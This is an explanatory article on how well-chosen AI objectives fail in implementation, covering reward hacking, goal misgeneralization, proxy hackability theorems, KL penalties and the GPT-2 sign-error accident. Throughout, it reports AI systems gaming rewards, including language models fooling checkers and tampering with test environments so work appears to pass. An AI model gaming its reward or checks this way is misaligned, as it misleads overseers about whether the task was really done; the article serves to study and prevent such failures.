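# Technical failures in specifying AI goals: how a well-chosen objective goes wrong in implementation

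## What is a technical failure in specifying a goal?

A technical failure in specifying a goal occurs when people choose a sound goal for an AI system but build a system that does something else. The subject belongs to AI safety, which studies how AI systems come to behave in ways their makers did not want. These failures arise because the designers of most modern AI systems write down a measure of success, the *objective*, rather than step-by-step instructions. A training process then adjusts the system, often over a very large number of attempts, until it scores well. Any difference between the measure and what the designers intended becomes part of what the system learns.

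A goal passes through several stages on its way into a machine, and an error can enter at each. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a robot that should carry a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The designers' intention may itself be poor, since the people in the house might rather keep their half-drunk coffee where it is. The written objective might include a bonus for reaching the shelf and a penalty for every second of delay, but omit a penalty for broken glasses. A programmer turning the objective into code may add the delay penalty instead of subtracting it, which rewards the robot for being slow. If every training run ended at the same shelf, the robot may learn to carry things to that shelf, whatever destination it receives later. Finally, the designers may fail to notice errors in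 how the robot behaves in a real kitchen. If they test it only on bare counters, they will not find out how it treats a counter full of glasses.

### Technical and philosophical failure

The distinction between a badly chosen goal and a badly implemented one comes from Yudkowsky (2006), an essay titled "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" and published in 2008 in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky sorted the possible failures of attempts to build an AI that benefits humanity into two "informal fuzzy categories". In a philosophical failure, people try to build the wrong thing, so even complete success would help nobody. In a technical failure, "the code does not do what you think it does", although the machine executes it exactly as written.

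The essay's example of a philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to implement a political system such as communism because they sincerely believe it will make people happier. If that belief is wrong, people end up worse off even if the AI implements the system perfectly.

The essay illustrates technical failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the other half. It classified every test photograph correctly. The Pentagon soon returned it, complaining that it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the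 network had learned to recognize the weather. The test didn't reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same difference in weather.

The story may well be apocryphal. Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a long investigation of the story's sources, found none either. The details also vary. The tanks are American in some versions and Soviet or plywood in others, the date ranges from the 1960s to the 1990s, and the giveaway is clouds, shadows, or the film development. The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a meeting in Los Angeles, which he recalled in a 2013 email some fifty years later. After a talk on detecting tanks in pictures, Fredkin suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that it had, and the project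 most likely behind the talk used a processing step that removes absolute brightness from images, which makes his suspicion doubtful.

Other cases of the same kind are better documented. The investigation mentions an image classifier that recognised horses by the copyright watermarks on their photographs. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Its engineers trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired in the past, and found after several months that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon wanted strong candidates, but the training data instead specified resemblance to earlier hires. It is unclear how far the company ever used the tool.

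### Three levels of specification

A *specification* is the written or coded form of an objective, including the reward, the training environment and the checks. Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification, using a scheme that originated at the AI company DeepMind. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes. It would have the robot move the mug on time without breaking anything. The *design specification* is what the designer actually puts into the system, such as a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is the behaviour people observe once the system is in use.

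Technical failures are gaps between these levels. If the designer forgets to include a penalty for broken glasses, the design differs from the ideal. If a robot has learned to go to one particular shelf, the gap is between design and behaviour, and the design itself may be flawless. A coding error such as a reversed sign is harder to classify because nobody intended it, but it belongs to the design specification, which is the version that goes into the system.

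The scheme does not cover philosophical failure, because the ideal specification is ideal only in the designer's judgment. All three levels can match on a goal that hurts people. Rudner and Toner acknowledge that a designer may be malicious or indifferent to harm, and they call a close match between ideal and revealed specification "necessary but not sufficient" for trustworthy AI.

### Reinforcement learning in one small house

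Most of the known cases come from *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate their theory with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. This section uses the same example, with a few time steps added, to introduce the vocabulary.

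At each moment the robot is in a *state*: the room it occupies, and which rooms are already clean. It takes an *action*, either cleaning the room or moving to the next one. A *reward function*, which is a rule or a piece of code, turns what happened into a number, here 1 for each room the robot cleans and 0 for anything else. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training consists of adjusting it. One attempt at the house, from the start in the attic to a halt after five actions, is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: the learner multiplies a reward by it once for every step of delay. If r_t is the reward at step t and γ the discount factor, the return is

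G = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + γ³·r_3 + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot cleans the attic, moves, cleans the bedroom, moves, and cleans the kitchen. Its rewards arrive after 0, 2 and 4 steps, so its return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656, or about 2.47. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1. Training makes the choices that led to higher returns more likely. The return includes only what the reward function measures, so if the robot knocks over a vase on the stairs and the reward function has no term for vases, the return is still 2.47.

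### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Designers train an AI system on a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *true reward* that would express their intention exactly. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

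Skalse and colleagues formally define a proxy as *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that each of the three rooms is truly worth 1, but the designers reward only the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone (1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (0), while the true reward ranks it below, 1 to 2, so the proxy is hackable. If the designers reward both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is not hackable. Small differences in the rooms' true values can also determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is not hackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1), although their true values are 2.5 and 3.

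This test concerns what could happen. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a proxy is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy will do good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to how designers choose a proxy. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one over the states and actions that some existing policy, the base policy, visits. The proxy looks sensible because it works in those cases, but training leads the policy to other states and actions, where the correlation may not hold.

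An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The order changed between episodes, but during training there was always an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It skilfully avoided obstacles while collecting one negative reward after another, even though its input included its past reward.

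*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, because both the right and wrong goals fit the training situations. "Visit the spheres in order" and "follow your partner" earned the same reward as long as the partner was an expert. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the system must still be able to do the intended task, and its behaviour must be consistent with the wrong goal, but it need not represent that goal internally. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a loss of capability. That is usually the milder fault, since an agent that does nothing scores about zero, while one that competently follows the wrong bot scores far below zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that better planning can cure incompetence but can make matters worse if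 the system has the wrong goal, because it then pursues that goal more effectively.

Whether goal misgeneralization counts as a specification error depends on how broadly "specification" is defined. Shah and colleagues call the specification correct in these cases because the agent was never rewarded for a wrong order. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment in the specification, so by their definition an environment where the partner is always right is a flaw in the specification. Another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* supports the broader definition. An agent in a grid world earned reward for collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present, and in longer episodes it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. The researchers fixed this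 by training the agent in 100-step episodes, which changed the environment but not the reward. Under either definition the failure is technical, because the designers chose a good goal but got a system that does not pursue it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can occur together. Telling them apart requires a second score that isn't used in training. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built small test worlds with such a score, hidden from the agent. If the reward and the hidden score differ, the specification is at fault. If they match and the agent still does badly, the problem is robustness.

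### How language models fit in

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows how to treat a language model as a policy. The state is the prompt and the text written so far, the action is the next piece of text, and an episode is one response. The model usually receives a reward only once, at the end of the response.

Developers usually begin by having the model imitate example answers. For the next stage they need a reward, and nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply. The method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of a textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gets around this by collecting people's judgments of which responses are better. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict those judgments, and its score serves as the reward function. The language model then trains to maximise

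average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the model as it was before this stage. The second term is the *KL penalty*, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it charges the model for drifting away from its original output. For each response the new model writes, one takes the logarithm of how much more likely that response has become; the divergence is the average. A response that is now a hundred times as likely contributes about 4.6, and with β at 0.05 that costs 0.23 points of reward. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from judgments of ordinary responses, and its predictions are least reliable for text unlike any of them.

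In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic *checker*. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the simplest form, a function that returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists two advantages: the score comes directly from running a program, and there is no reward model to train. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends checkers wherever a task allows them, because they return the same score every time and cost almost nothing to run, whereas a reward model is an approximation with errors that training can exploit. It acknowledges that checkers mostly can't be used for open-ended helpfulness.

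A checker is still a proxy. Passing a set of tests is evidence that code works, but code can pass and still be wrong. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classes both reward models and checkers as proxy rewards. It also reports that several developers, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have recently dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve the result. Without the penalty, more depends on the checker being right.

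For language models, "reward hacking" covers several behaviours. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the environment in which the code runs, and neglecting any quality that nobody measures. It cites a test of such behaviour in two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The base version exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and a version with heavy reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The test covered only one model family under one protocol, so the result suggests that training has an effect but doesn't establish how general that effect is.

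### Where the line blurs

Yudkowsky called the border between technical and philosophical failure thin, because working out what one wants often takes deep technical understanding. For example, a simulated boat that was rewarded for its game score went round in circles hitting bonus targets and never finished its race. The boat's code and behaviour are consistent with saying that the designer chose a bad goal, points, and implemented it faithfully, or that the designer chose a good goal, winning the race, and implemented it badly by counting points.

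Whether exploiting a loophole counts as a failure depends on what the researcher wants. Krakovna and colleagues note that researchers who use video games to compare learning algorithms only want to know whether an algorithm can collect the reward, so they see finding a loophole as a sign of strength. In another of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for getting the bottom face of the red block high up, and it turned the block over. This is a clever solution to someone testing algorithms, but useless to someone who wants stacked blocks. Unexpected solutions can also be good ones. Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, astonished human experts just as much, but people welcomed it. Krakovna and colleagues put both solutions on one spectrum and say they have no objective way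 to tell the good surprises from the bad.

The designers' own account of what they wanted can settle most cases. A failure counts as technical here if the designers would consider it a mistake given their stated intention. The boat's designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, so theirs was a technical failure, as was Amazon's. If the boat's designers had wanted only points, its behaviour would not have been a technical failure.

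The rule depends on an accurate statement of what the developer wanted. Rudner and Toner treat social media feeds that spread extremist material as a case of misspecification, because the companies' ideal would "presumably" have been to hold users' attention without radicalising any of them. That classification is right if a company did want this and its engineers made the technical error of specifying only time spent on the site. But if the company only ever wanted time on the site, the feed works as intended, and the fault lies in the goal.

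## Why can a small error in an objective cause a large failure?

The damage from a faulty objective depends less on the size of the error than on which options it affects. An optimizer is any process that searches among options for the one with the highest score, so an error that puts one bad option at the top of the ranking can matter more than hundreds of errors further down.

Suppose a system can take any of 1,000 actions, and its designers give it a table listing the value of each. The table is correct for 999 of them, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The last action has a true value of −100 but is listed at +100. A system that picks one action at random takes the bad one 0.1% of the time. If it picks ten at random and takes the one with the highest listed value, it takes the bad action whenever that action is among the ten, which is about 1% of the time. For n picks,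 the chance is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With 1,000 picks this is only about 63%, because the same action can be picked more than once.

| Search | Chance of taking the bad action | Average true value of the action taken |
|---|---|---|
| One random pick | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| Best of 10 picks | 1% | 8.0 |
| Best of 100 picks | 9.5% | −0.6 |
| Best of 1,000 picks | 63% | −60 |
| All 1,000 actions compared | 100% | −100 |

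A little search improves the outcome because almost all of the table's entries are correct, but more search makes the outcome far worse than picking at random. Most people inspecting the table would also think it was fine, because its average error is only 0.2 and someone who checked 100 random entries would miss the bad one about 90% of the time.

Other errors in the same table would do almost nothing. If it listed the best action at −100 instead of 10, a full search would take the second best and lose about 0.01. If it added 50 to every entry, the system would make the same choice, even though the average error would be 250 times as large. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about rewards for language models, where a constant error leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so choosing the best of many outputs does no harm.

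In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of selection, in which a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks one. They compared it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. They proved that, under conditions that best-of-n selection meets, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall as in the table, or fall and then rise. An imperfect reward model therefore doesn't always lead to a collapse, because the outcome depends on how true quality varies with the score.

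### Errors that do nothing until a threshold

An error can also grow for a long time without changing the best policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent learns to cross a grid of 25 squares. The agent earns +10 for reaching the goal and −10 for falling into a pit, either of which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.95. The goal is eight moves from the start, and the nearest pit is four. Students can edit the rewards and watch what the agent learns.

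Suppose a student changes the pit's reward to R. The returns for walking straight to the goal and straight to the pit are

goal: 10·0.95⁷ − 0.1·(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

pit: R·0.95³ − 0.1·(1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857·R − 0.285

Going to the goal and going to the pit give equal returns when the pit's reward, R, is 7.774. Below that value, the best policy still goes to the goal, even if the pit's reward is wrong by more than 17 points. Above it, the best policy goes to the pit, and its return under the original rewards drops directly from 6.38 to −8.86. When Jueng set the pit's reward to +20, the agent learned to seek the pit in all ten training runs.

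With a reward of +5, all ten runs also ended in the pit, although the best policy for that reward still goes to the goal. The pit was nearby, and the agent kept falling into it, which ended the episode before it could discover the goal. Jueng first took this for reward hacking but now calls it a failure of exploration. The two look the same, and distinguishing them requires comparing the agent's behaviour with the computed best policy, which is easy on a grid of 25 squares but impossible for a language model.

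Language models can show a similar tipping point. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), small models solved problems legitimately for a while, then went back to hacking. The researchers suspected that legitimate solutions were earning too little reward, so they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. The lower they set the limit, the sooner the hacking returned. When they made the problems easier instead, one of the two models never went back to hacking, while the other, which still solved fewer problems, did. As in the grid, the outcome depended on how the faulty reward compared with the reward for doing the task.

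### Which proxies are safe to optimize?

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy can be safe however the search proceeds. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its average return under the true reward. In symbols, the proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, on any sufficiently rich set of policies, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Some changes to a reward preserve this order, such as doubling every reward or adding a potential-based shaping reward (a bonus designed to cancel out), but leaving out something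 that matters does not.

In the cleaning robot example, a proxy that is unhackable when the robot either cleans a room or doesn't becomes hackable when its policy can involve chance. Each of the three rooms is truly worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. Policy A cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, so its average return is 0.6 under both rewards. Policy B cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so it averages 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. The proxy is hackable because it ranks A above B, while the true reward ranks B above A.

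The general argument relies on return being a weighted sum. Each reward is multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state, and the results are added. If a policy can shift these counts slightly in any possible direction, and the intended and implemented rewards differ in which shifts increase return, then some small shift raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

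The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that the agent can reach every state. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. A set of policies is "rich" if it contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. The policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward form a rich set, so the theorem still applies when only well-trained agents are considered.

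Skalse and colleagues proved, however, that a finite set of policies always has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof was missing a condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, and corrected the theorem. It also extended the main result to agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment, for which there is no such guarantee even with a finite set of policies.

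The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues themselves give the example of a dishwashing robot that somehow solved climate change. It would earn little reward for its dishes but a great deal of true reward, so the dishwashing reward counts as hackable, even though no training run is going to find that policy. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, whereas measures of distance between reward functions quantify the difference.

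*Correlated Proxies* calls the condition too restrictive and sets a threshold instead. It counts a correlated proxy as hackable only if optimizing it leads to less true reward than the existing base policy already earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as

J(π_proxy) < J(π_base)

where J is the true return and π_proxy is the best policy for the proxy. This version ignores policies that nobody would find by optimizing the proxy. It also accepts a mediocre result as long as it is no worse than the starting point.

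### A learned reward can be accurate on average and still fail

Developers who learn a reward function from human judgments can measure its average error on data similar to its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a low average error does not guarantee a good policy. They measure a policy by its *regret*, the true reward lost by following it instead of the best policy, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

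The proof constructs a bad reward model. It starts with a high-regret policy whose actions rarely appear in the training data. The learned reward is very large for those actions and correct everywhere else. The average error stays small because those actions are so rare in the data, but the bad policy is now the best one under the learned reward. The table of 1,000 actions is an example. True values range from −100 to 10, so an average error of 0.2 is less than 0.2% of the range, yet a full search produces a regret of 1.

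Fluri and colleagues also show that if the data covers every possible action, a small enough average error guarantees low regret, but the error may have to be very small. To make the −100 action look best in the table, the errors must add up to at least 110 points, or 0.11 per entry. An average error below 0.11, a thousandth of the range, therefore rules this failure out. With a million equally common actions, the limit would be a millionth of the range. A language model can write vastly more responses than that, and some are extremely rare in any training set.

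Their example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The reward model learns from many refusals and many harmful answers, but perhaps never from a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. It could wrongly give such an answer a high score with no visible increase in its average error, and training could then steer the chatbot towards answers like it. Adding that style to the data would fix only one of countless such cases. If there are enough bad policies that have no actions in common, no training data can cover them all well enough to rule out this kind of failure.

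This is a worst-case result. A dataset counts as unsafe if any conceivable reward model fits the data and leads to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues note that neural networks usually do better than the worst case, and they leave open how many real failures the theorem explains. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism in practice: high scores correlate with real quality early in training, until strong optimization pushes the model towards outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered.

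Errors in learned rewards can occur in ordinary cases as well as rare ones. People may judge a short clip of behaviour partly by what they expect to happen next, but a common learning method assumes they judge only the clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that the method can then learn expected future reward as if it were reward in itself. A robot trained this way might get as much reward for standing in a place from which it could finish the job as for finishing it.

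### Do more capable systems do worse?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on this question. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these simulations. Four gave the right considerations the wrong weights, four measured the wrong quantity, and one monitored only part of the road. The researchers then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

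For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents improved at earning the proxy, and in four of those it dropped suddenly. The clearest case was a highway where cars had to merge from a ramp. The true reward was based on short commutes, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. With smaller networks, the car on the ramp merged, which slowed the others a little. Above a certain size, the network stopped its car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

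Most of these proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even in agents that were already hacking, but average speed on the merging highway did not. *Correlated Proxies* later found a clear positive correlation for speed in traffic, using a policy that drives much like a person. High average speed is a good sign of short commutes when all the drivers are trying to get somewhere, but not when a car can raise the average by standing still.

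Four of the nine proxies did no harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks usually flew better and survived longer, which also raised their scores. The experiments show that sudden drops happen, but not how common they are, since the researchers picked the nine proxies themselves.

Later work has confirmed that true performance can collapse while the reward keeps rising. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained a language model with a checker the model could fool. The share of answers that passed the checker rose to 86%, while the share that were correct peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

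The effect of model size is less clear than it seemed in 2022. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using a reward that checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. A much larger model, acting as judge, found hacking in 42.6% of answers from a model with 2 billion parameters, but in only 18.3% from one with 32 billion. Even so, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers worse than those it gave before this training. A reward that also compared answers with a reference cut the hacking rate at that size to 11.9%.

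*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reward hacking neither rose nor fell with model size. Its larger models gave better medical answers, but the share of newly earned credit that a stronger panel of judges rejected grew at about the same rate in all three sizes. One possible explanation for the mixed results is that a larger language model starts out better at the real task, so it can earn more reward through honest work and has less to gain from cheating. The networks in the 2022 experiments did not start with this advantage. The experiments in which small models returned to hacking when honest solutions were scarce fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it across all these settings.

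Pan and colleagues also noted that the sudden drops came with "little prior warning". The method in *SimHack* (2026) can give some warning by simulating a new run before training begins, based on how hacking developed in some reference runs. Its predictions of when hacking would start held up when the researchers changed the model size, the learning rate, the order of prompts or the number of attempts per prompt. The method is for comparing the risk of different training set-ups and does not reproduce a full run in detail.

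### When a KL penalty fails to limit the damage

The KL penalty should keep a language model near responses that the reward model can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when it succeeds. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

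e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

Stock market returns are heavy-tailed, while a bell curve is light-tailed.

Suppose the error has a heavy tail, exceeding x with probability 1/x³. One in a billion of the original model's responses then has an error above 1,000. If the trained model writes such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 15, while the KL divergence is only about 0.15. With a penalty weight β of 0.05, the penalty is less than a hundredth of a point. If the model instead writes responses with errors above a million, once in every 100,000 responses, the average gain is still about 15, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003.

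True quality barely changes, because nearly all the responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues proved the general version: if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed because of its errors and true quality is light-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the original model, yet are no better than it. With light-tailed errors, a large gain in proxy reward requires a large divergence. For example, if the chance of an error exceeding x is e^(−x), gaining about 10 points requires a divergence of about 10, however extreme the chosen errors are. If light-tailed errors are also independent of true quality, weakening the divergence penalty increases the optimal policy's true quality, without limit if true quality is unbounded.

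To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. If a model produced the highest-scoring one in 1% of its outputs, its divergence would be 13.35 and its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. They could search only a tiny part of all possible texts, so they can't rule out texts with more extreme scores.

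Light tails alone don't prevent optimization from lowering true quality. Kwa and colleagues point to 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which too much optimization had this effect, even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. They favor the explanation that errors depend on quality, meaning that the responses a reward model overrates may also tend to be bad ones. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

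A bounded reward, such as a checker's score of 0 or 1, removes the heavy tail. But bounding a reward can introduce its own error. If a trading program's reward stops changing beyond a certain gain or loss, the program has no reason to prefer a loss at that limit to one ten times larger.

For agents that act over many steps, the usual penalty has another weakness. It compares the actions of the new and old policies, but one unusual turn of the wheel can take a car to places the old policy never reached. *Correlated Proxies* recommends comparing how often the policies visit each state and take each action there, and reports that this gave better true reward in all its test environments.

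### Do these results matter if optimization is limited?

The theorems describe the worst case, and no real training run searches everything, so they don't predict that a particular system will fail. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues observed that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. *Correlated Proxies* proves that, with a strong enough penalty for leaving the base policy, the penalized proxy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty can be weaker when the proxy correlates better with the true reward.

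A search far short of unlimited can still do serious damage. In the table of 1,000 actions, the highest-scoring of 100 random picks is worse on average than a single random pick. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous than random picking because once an attempt hits the faulty entry and receives +100, training makes that action more likely in every later attempt, so one lucky hit can be enough to cause the failure.

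Stopping early is a sensible precaution when someone can measure true performance and see where it peaks. Without that measure, a developer sees only the reward rising. Weak optimization can also cause failures. The agent that fell into the +5 pit would have reached the goal under the same reward if it had searched more thoroughly.

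## What happens when an objective is given the wrong sign?

Multiplying an objective by −1 reverses its ranking of policies, so the best policy gets the lowest score. Programmers can easily make this mistake because some training software maximizes a reward and some minimizes a loss, and converting one into the other takes a minus sign. Usually the system then fails to learn anything useful, and someone fixes the code. In a 2019 accident at OpenAI, however, the system became very good at producing what its designers wanted to avoid.

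### The GPT-2 accident

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human judgments. In one task, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book for 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers wanted the continuation to be positive and happy. Raters hired through Scale AI picked the best of four continuations at a time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained GPT-2 to maximize the reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

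While reorganizing the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The resulting model wrote natural English, but all of it was sexually explicit, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent.

The raters' instructions explain why the text was explicit rather than gloomy, as one might expect from the opposite of "happy". The researchers had told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if its attitude was positive. Explicit continuations therefore lost their comparisons, and the reward model learned to give them very low scores. The wrong sign turned these into the highest scores, so training favored explicit text.

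The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. Raters may have seen it much earlier. In some experiments the team collected new ratings throughout training, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the work, reports that ratings usually took about 30 minutes to arrive. But raters could respond only by picking one of four continuations, even if all four were explicit.

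Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers can pull to stop the production line when they spot a defect. Any rater could have used it to stop the training. This only works if raters see what the model is currently writing, which they don't when developers collect all the ratings in advance. An automatic stop might also have worked. When the team collected ratings during training, some comparisons included two continuations from the original model and two from the current one. It would have been easy to detect if the current model suddenly lost nearly all of these comparisons.

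### Why the text was fluent

The KL penalty determines whether a sign error produces fluent text or gibberish. As before, π_ref is the original model, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty. The policy π that maximizes average reward minus β·KL(π, π_ref) is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

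β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*).

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

If the code negates only the reward, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(−r(y)/β). Responses that raters disliked become more common, but each response is still weighted by its probability under the original model, so text that GPT-2 would almost never write remains just as improbable in practice.

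Negating the whole objective has a different effect, because it turns the penalty for drifting into a bonus. Training then pushes the policy as far from π* as possible, and the best policy always gives the single response that π* makes least likely. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, and their average probability is one in 10^113. The team's method of adjusting β during training would have made this worse, because it raised β whenever the divergence exceeded a target, which would have increased the bonus for drifting.

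Suppose that β is 1 and the model can write only four texts:

| Text | Reward | Original model | Correct objective | Only the reward negated | Whole objective negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 90% | 57.5% | 37.6% | 0% |
| Pleasant | +2 | 9% | 42.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Offensive | −5 | 1% | 0.004% | 61.9% | 0% |
| Gibberish | 0 | one in 10^100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 100% |

With only the reward negated, the weights are 0.90 for neutral text, 0.09·e^(−2) = 0.012 for pleasant text and 0.01·e^5 = 1.484 for offensive text. Offensive text therefore has 1.484/2.396, or 62%, of the total weight. In the last column, a model that always writes the offensive text scores 5 for the reversed reward and 4.6 for divergence from the original model. A model that always writes the gibberish scores 0 for the reward but about 230 for divergence.

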